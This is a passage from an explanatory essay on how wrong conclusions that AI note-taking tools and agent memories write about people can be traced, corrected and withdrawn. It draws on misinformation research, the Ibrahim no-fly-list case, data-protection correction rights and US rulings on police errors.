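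The note also includes its source, so a later reader can open the message. Some systems already do this. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes one that ties stored facts to citations and keeps a timeline of changes. The software can also check a note against its source before saving it, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes. Filters that select notes by recency or relevance can't replace this check, because a false note about Reed can be just as recent and relevant as a true one.

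*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports better results on memory tests when notes keep their source and role, but this requires more computation. The council would also have to keep old messages for longer and control who can open them. The linked source may still leave out the evidence that matters most, such as the contractor's emails.

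Sometimes an agent needs to record a guess, for instance because a delay might put a tenant in danger. It should mark that sentence as a guess, because one heading above a whole paragraph isn't enough, as Rathbun's post shows. It should also give the reason for the guess and set an expiry date, perhaps two weeks later. The guess should lapse on that date unless a person has confirmed it from evidence, even if the agent has used it often.

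When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that their agents seldom looked up, memory shrank by about 60% to 85%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that notes can expire with little loss of accuracy, but their rule would be a bad one for guesses about people. It keeps whatever the agent looks up often, so it would keep a suspicion of Reed that the agent looked up every time his name came up.

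Some correct guesses will also expire. Bullying or fraud may become visible only over months, from incidents that look trivial individually. Dated events can stay on file longer than guesses, and the agent can pass a serious concern to a person before it lapses. Notes that depend on an expired guess also need attention. *PACMI* (2026) tested software that traces such notes and marks them as doubtful. The software made the agent's memory more accurate but produced no statistically significant improvement in its final answers, and it needed information beforehand about which notes depended on which.

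If Reed could read the agent's notes about him, he would probably have mentioned the contractor on 7 April, which would have settled the matter. Letting him read them is the easiest way to correct a mistake, because he knows the answer and has every reason to give it. But openness makes an agent less useful for confidential work. A note might contain a colleague's complaint about Reed, or a tenant's account of a violent partner who also has access to the file. The council will need exceptions, and a named person should decide each one and set a date to review it. Some staff will also dispute accurate notes, which takes time.

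Finally, a person should decide whether any conclusion about someone moves from the agent's own notes into a shared record, such as an appraisal, a case file, a report to a manager or another agent's memory. Whoever decides should first open the sources behind the conclusion and, where it's safe, ask the person it describes. In Reed's case that would mean reading one message and making one phone call.

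This rule makes agents less useful, because people buy them partly to avoid having to answer their questions. If an agent proposed six conclusions a day and each took ten minutes to check, the manager would spend an hour a day checking them and would soon be tempted to approve them unread. She can reduce the number by having the agent report events without drawing conclusions. A report that "three repairs are late, and two tenants were not told" gives her enough to start asking why.

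## Correcting a wrong conclusion after it has been filed

Some wrong conclusions will get past every check, so an organisation also needs a way to withdraw them. In the version of events where Helen Ross pasted the tool's draft into Mr Carr's file unchanged, he asks in June why the dry flat went to somebody else. The council sends him the panel's minutes, which read "Unsuitable owing to suicide risk". He rings Ross to say he wasn't suicidal and never said he was. She can't check what he said against the recording, because the tool deleted it at the beginning of April.

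### A damaged file and a wrong conclusion

If a faulty disk had damaged Mr Carr's tenancy agreement instead, a technician could have restored it in a few minutes by copying last night's backup over it. She would know which version was good and where the damaged one was. She could also check the repair by having a computer calculate a short fingerprint from the contents of the backup and another from the restored file. If the two match, the repair is complete.

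Ross has none of these advantages. No correct version of sentence 4 ever existed, and deleting it would also remove the possible warning. The claim appears in three later documents. Several people remember it, and another tenant has moved into the flat.

But this comparison is between a well-kept file and a badly documented conclusion. Many files have no backup, and someone who loses the only photographs of a dead parent can't restore them. Backups can also contain errors. If a fault has been altering a rent ledger since January and nobody notices until July, six months of backups will include the wrong figures. Restoring the ledger also won't undo any eviction letters the council has sent because of them.

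Some conclusions are easy to refute. When Draft One turned "no threats" into previous threats in the Australian test, an officer settled the matter by comparing the report with the body-camera footage, which was a reliable record. Mr Carr can also help by explaining what he meant.

How hard an error is to correct depends more on what evidence survives and who has already relied on the error than on whether it is in a file or a judgement. A recording helps only with the evidence. If a magistrate had refused someone bail because of the invented threats, the footage would show that the report was wrong, but the person would still have spent time in a cell. In most offices, wrong conclusions about people are probably worse than errors in files in both respects, because organisations routinely back up their computers but delete recordings, though nobody seems to have measured this.

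### Beliefs that outlast a correction

People can keep relying on a claim after someone withdraws it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the classic experiment, by Johnson and Seifert, in which people read a series of short statements about a warehouse fire. An early statement implied that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and a later one corrected it. In experiments of this kind, people who are asked why the fire spread so fast often still mention the materials. Some do so even though they remember the correction, or heard beforehand that false information tends to linger.

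One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap. Without the careless storage, the reader has no cause for the fire, so she may go back to the explanation she knows is doubtful. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews two accounts based on memory. In both, the original claim stays in memory and competes with the correction. The reader may never have connected the two properly, or a cue may bring back the familiar claim without the correction. A housing officer who sees Mr Carr's name might remember "suicide" immediately but need some effort to remember that Ross withdrew it.

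In some analyses, claims that have been corrected still influence people, but only slightly on average. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05, or a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's answers, and was barely statistically significant. Other pooled estimates are much larger, and even a small average could include a few claims that people keep relying on after they are corrected.

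Most of those experiments concerned events such as fires. The results may differ for claims about people, as *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with about 300 participants each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from his acquaintances. Most were dull, such as that he sang in the car. One group read a statement that John had done something bad, and later a message in capital letters retracting it. A second group read the bad statement without the retraction, and a third read neither. Everyone then rated how likeable John was on a seven-point scale.

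| What participants read about John | Points lost without a retraction | Points lost after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| He had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (could be chance) |
| He kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| He cut down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | None |

*Did he or didn’t he?* concludes that the retracted claim kept some influence in the second experiment and none in the other two. The result of the first experiment is less clear. About a fifth of the damage remained after the retraction, the same share as for the dog, but the damage was smaller to begin with, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the remainder from zero. A further test could not rule out a lasting effect either.

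The idea of a gap doesn't explain the pattern very well. Participants also read that John's dog had gone to the vet with a head injury, and the retraction didn't explain the injury. But in the third experiment they read that the neighbours' tree had gone, and John's reputation recovered completely even though the retraction didn't explain that either.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers is closer to Mr Carr's case. In that study, a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression still made people judge the patient more negatively after it had been clearly retracted. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest this happened because the diagnosis fitted beliefs people already had about mental illness. "Suicidal ideation" isn't a diagnosis, but readers bring similar beliefs to it. By contrast, readers in an earlier experiment by Ecker and Rodricks completely disregarded a retracted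 claim that a student had slapped his girlfriend.

People also keep beliefs they have built on a claim after the claim has been withdrawn, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. After the researchers admitted this, students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. Explaining belief perseverance to the students largely removed the difference. Similarly, the panel that refused Mr Carr the flat might stop believing he is suicidal but keep a vague sense that he is fragile.

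A correction that supplies another cause for the fire, such as arson, can remove the original claim's continued influence, probably because it fills the gap left by the retracted cause. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when that source was credible, when people had met the claim several times, or when the correction came late. Mr Carr's file has all three disadvantages. The claim had a social worker's name on it, it appeared in several documents, and the correction comes more than three months later, whereas a whole session of the John experiments took about eight minutes.

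The participants in these experiments didn't have to give John a flat and wouldn't have been blamed if he had come to harm. Caution alone might make a housing panel slower than they were to accept a retraction about suicide.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the no-fly list

The case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, did not involve AI, but it shows how long an official correction can take. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in a form about her in November 2004. The form listed six government databases, and he was supposed to tick the ones she should *not* be in. He instead ticked the four he wanted her in and left the other two blank, which put her on the no-fly list and in a border database.

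On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport on her way to a conference. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then took her off the list. She flew to Hawaii the next day and later home to Malaysia.

The error could have been corrected quickly if it had been only in the no-fly list. But on 3 January an official in the State Department's visa office was working through a stack of visas to revoke, including Ibrahim's. The stack was based on entries from the FBI office that had received Kelley's form. The official wrote that the entries contained "virtually no derogatory information", and that there was no time to contact each agent, which was the only way to learn why the FBI was investigating each person. The office would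 therefore treat any investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible. It revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. A colleague explained to the embassy that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later".

Ibrahim asked for a review of her records in March 2005. Officials replied a year later that they had corrected any records that needed correcting, but did not say whether hers were among them. By then she had sued. Officials removed her from the central terrorism database in September 2006, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May. The trial record contains no reason for the last two changes. Kelley learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

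Judge William Alsup ruled in Ibrahim's favour in January 2014, after a five-day trial at which the government accepted that she was not a threat and never had been. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, Alsup (2014) compared this kind of information to "a bad credit report that will never go away", because correcting the central database would not automatically correct the copies already sent to other agencies. He ordered the agencies to search every database for the 2004 listings and either delete each one or add a correction in the same paragraph, stating that the listing was wrong and that nobody should rely on it. Officials had to swear that they had done this, and to tell Ibrahim that she was no longer on the no-fly list.

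It is less clear how much of Ibrahim's trouble came from the misread form. Kelley did mean to put her in the database that visa officers consult, so she might have lost her visa even if he had ticked the right boxes. Officials refused her new visas in 2009 and 2013, and one of them wrote "(Terrorist)" on the first refusal. Alsup read the classified information behind both refusals and found that it was different from Kelley's form and, if accurate, would justify them. Ibrahim has never seen that information. The government also put her back in the central database in 2009, under a secret exception to its own standard.

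Unlike Mr Carr, Ibrahim could point to a surviving form, and anyone who compared the ticks with the instructions could see what had gone wrong. She also had lawyers who worked without pay in the hope of recovering their fees if they won. In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit was still dealing with those fees, and she had not been back to the United States. A council tenant with one wrong sentence in his file is unlikely to find a law firm willing to work on those terms.

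### Rights to correction

Most people have to ask the organisation that holds the record to correct it. The main rights in Europe and the United States differ in whom they cover and what happens if the organisation refuses.

| | EU and UK GDPR | US Privacy Act of 1974 | US health privacy rules (HIPAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose records | Most organisations, with separate rules for law enforcement | Federal agencies, with many exemptions for law enforcement | Most healthcare providers, and health insurers |
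| What a person can ask for | Correction of inaccurate data, completion of incomplete data | Amendment of anything inaccurate, irrelevant, out of date or incomplete | Amendment, unless the record is accurate and complete |
| Time limit | One month, or up to three for difficult requests | Ten working days to acknowledge the request | 60 days, with one extension of 30 |
| After a refusal | Complaint to the regulator, or court | Appeal within the agency, a statement of disagreement on file, then court | A statement of disagreement on file |
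| Who else must hear of a correction | Everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Recipients whom the agency logged | People the patient names, and anyone known to hold the information who might rely on it to the patient's harm |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets Mr Carr ask the council to stop using the sentence while it checks the sentence's accuracy. The Privacy Act would not have helped Ibrahim, because it protects only citizens, permanent residents and, since a later extension, citizens of certain allied countries. HIPAA lets a clinic refuse to amend a record that another clinic wrote, unless the author is no longer available, so a patient may have to ask the clinic that wrote the record to correct it.

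All three work better for facts than for judgements. Mr Carr can show that he is 52. If he disputes a social worker's opinion, the council can answer that the record is accurate because she did hold that opinion. The UK regulator's guidance accepts this argument if the record makes clear that the statement is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. American courts have mostly read the Privacy Act the same way.

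In the leading European case, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, even though the comments were opinions. The court added that he could not use the right to correction to improve his answers afterwards. An exam is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record of that.

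The court gave examples of what could be inaccurate. Someone might have mixed up two candidates' scripts, or lost some of the pages. The examiner's comments might also not accurately record what the examiner thought of the answers. That last example could help Mr Carr. He can't prove what was in his mind in March, but Ross can confirm that she never judged him suicidal. The sentence is then an inaccurate record of her opinion, whatever he was feeling. The council might reply that she adopted the opinion when she filed it under her name, and a court could agree.

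To use these rights, a person also has to know that the sentence exists. Mr Carr learned of it because he lost a flat and asked why. The GDPR requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate even if nobody complains, but an organisation that doesn't check its filed notes won't know what to correct.

### Negligent police errors

In American criminal cases, a defendant can try to stop prosecutors from using evidence that police obtained through a false statement, but this is difficult when the error was careless. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court let defendants challenge the sworn statement behind a search warrant. The defendant has to show that an officer included a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that there wouldn't have been enough reason for the warrant without it. Negligence or an innocent mistake is not enough.

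*Herring v. United States* (2009) concerned an arrest caused by a database error. Bennie Dean Herring had gone to collect something from his impounded truck in Alabama. A neighbouring county's computer showed a warrant for his arrest, which the county had withdrawn five months earlier. Officers arrested him, searched him and his truck, and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The neighbouring county's staff discovered the error within about 15 minutes, after the search. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that prosecutors could use the evidence, because the error was isolated negligence and not closely connected to the arrest. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, warned that errors in large, connected databases endanger people's liberty.

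Suppose an AI draft leaves out the "no" in "the man has made no threats". An officer skims the draft and swears to it, and a judge issues a warrant based on the error. To challenge the warrant, the man would have to show that the officer was reckless and not just careless. He might argue that it is reckless to swear to text she hasn't read, but she will probably say that she read it and missed the error. The experiments on reviewers make that quite believable.

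The majority in *Herring* did accept that recurring or systemic negligence might justify excluding evidence. Saved first drafts could show that a department's tool regularly drops the word "no" and that officers regularly miss the omission. A department that never counts such errors can more easily describe each one as isolated. Neither ruling stops a defendant from disputing a false statement at trial or requires anyone to correct the police record.

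### Withdrawing the conclusion about Mr Carr

Ross's council can do more than the law requires, and most of the work takes a day or two. To stop people relying on the sentence while Ross looks into it, the council first puts a notice at the top of Mr Carr's record: "Statements about suicide in this file are under review. Do not use them in any decision. Contact Helen Ross." Because the statement concerns danger, Ross also asks Mr Carr directly, on the same phone call, whether he is having thoughts of suicide now. If he is, she arranges help and writes a new entry with that day's date. His answer doesn't prove anything about March, but it means nobody has to rely on the March entry to keep him safe.

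She then marks the entry itself. She can't quote the recording, so she has to separate what she remembers from what Mr Carr has told her since:

> Correction, 18 June, Helen Ross. I withdraw sentence 4 of this entry, about Mr Carr's mental health. A note-taking tool wrote it and I filed it without checking it. I remember him being fed up about his calls to the housing office. I did not ask him about suicide, and nobody assessed his risk that day. Mr Carr says that he was talking about the phone queue. The recording no longer exists.

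The correction gives the reader another explanation for the remark without claiming that he wasn't suicidal, which would also be unsupported. It appears where sentence 4 was, as in Alsup's order, because a correction on a separate page is easy to miss. It comes from Ross because the claim appeared to come from her. It leaves out the words "suicidal ideation" so that a colleague who skims it, or a search tool that picks out phrases, is less likely to bring the claim back.

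Researchers quoted in Professional Social Work warn that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors from AI tools. If Ross expects a disciplinary hearing, she may say nothing or quietly edit the entry rather than admit she filed it without checking it. The council will hear about more errors if it treats a prompt correction as good work and disciplines only people who hide mistakes.

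Next she traces the copies. Searching for the exact phrase isn't enough, because some writers changed the wording.

| Document | What it says | Does a search for "suicidal ideation" find it? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral, 20 March | "Mr Carr expressed suicidal ideation." | Yes | Its author withdraws the sentence and adds the four phone calls |
| Entry about the missed appointment, April | "Disengagement" | No | Its author changes this to "missed an appointment" and adds his reason |
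| Summary for the panel, May | "History of suicidal ideation; recent disengagement from services" | Yes | The housing officer withdraws both statements |
| Panel's minutes | "Unsuitable owing to suicide risk" | No | They stay, with a note that the panel relied on a withdrawn statement |

The April entry is the easiest to overlook, since the missed appointment was real. Ross finds it by checking the system's log for everyone who opened the March entry and then reading what they wrote afterwards. Mr Carr says he was at the hospital about his back that morning, and a letter in the file confirms it. Without the letter, the entry should say only that this was his explanation. The log won't show who read a printout or heard about him in a meeting, so Ross also asks everyone she finds in the log whom they told. If the council uses an AI agent, somebody also has to search its stored notes.

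Everyone who received the claim should then get the correction, with a request to confirm that they have changed their own copy. A message such as "please disregard the previous information about Mr Carr" would leave them remembering the claim and wondering what had changed. Ross should tell them what Mr Carr was talking about and why he missed the appointment. She shouldn't send the correction to the whole department, because most people there have never heard the claim that Mr Carr was suicidal and would learn of it from the correction. She should keep a signed list of each place she checked, what she found and who confirmed the change. She should give Mr Carr a copy so he doesn't have to trust a vague assurance, as Ibrahim was expected to.

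The council also has to choose between deleting the original sentence and leaving it visible with a correction. Deletion protects Mr Carr from readers who would remember the label and forget that Ross withdrew it, and the study of retracted diagnoses suggests that some would. But if the council deletes the sentence, the panel's decision will make no sense to anyone who reviews it, and Mr Carr will lose his best evidence for a complaint. Researchers quoted in Professional Social Work also point out that people use their records to understand important events in their lives and to seek redress. Mr Carr, for example, may read his file in ten years to find out why the council left him in a mouldy flat.

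Because the panel acted on the sentence, the best choice here is to remove it from the working record and keep the original in a restricted log, where Mr Carr, an auditor or a court can see it but a colleague preparing for a visit can't. If nobody had used the sentence, deleting it would be simpler, as long as the correction still mentioned the remark and Mr Carr didn't want the original kept. An entry about another person, put in his file by mistake, should be removed from it entirely. An honest diagnosis that later proved wrong may explain the treatment the patient had, and the UK regulator's guidance suggests keeping both that diagnosis and the later one.

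The last task is to reopen the decisions. The council could ask the same panel to think again and ignore what it read about suicide, but the experiments give little reason to trust that instruction. Its members might also want to show that they were right the first time. It is better to ask someone who has never seen the withdrawn text. She gets a new half-page on Mr Carr's housing need, his back problem and the history of the repair, but not the old minutes. She then judges whether the ninth-floor flat would have suited him. She may decide that it wouldn't, perhaps because the lift often breaks down and he can't manage nine flights of stairs.

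If she decides that the flat would have suited Mr Carr, the council still can't evict the new tenant. It can offer him the next suitable flat and repair the mould while he waits. It can also look for smaller decisions that nobody recorded. For example, a plumber may have put off a visit because he didn't want to go alone to see a man described as a suicide risk.

A small organisation may not have anyone who is unfamiliar with the case, but it could borrow a reader from another team or a neighbouring council. It also can't follow the full procedure for every error. If a draft puts a detail about someone's pet in the wrong file, a member of staff can delete the sentence. The full procedure is for conclusions that have affected a decision or could affect someone's care, home, job or liberty.

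The council can still run something like the technician's fingerprint test. In September, Ross's manager gives the working record to a colleague who doesn't know Mr Carr and asks her to list the risks she would prepare for before a visit. If she lists suicide, the manager asks which document gave her that idea, and Ross corrects that document too.
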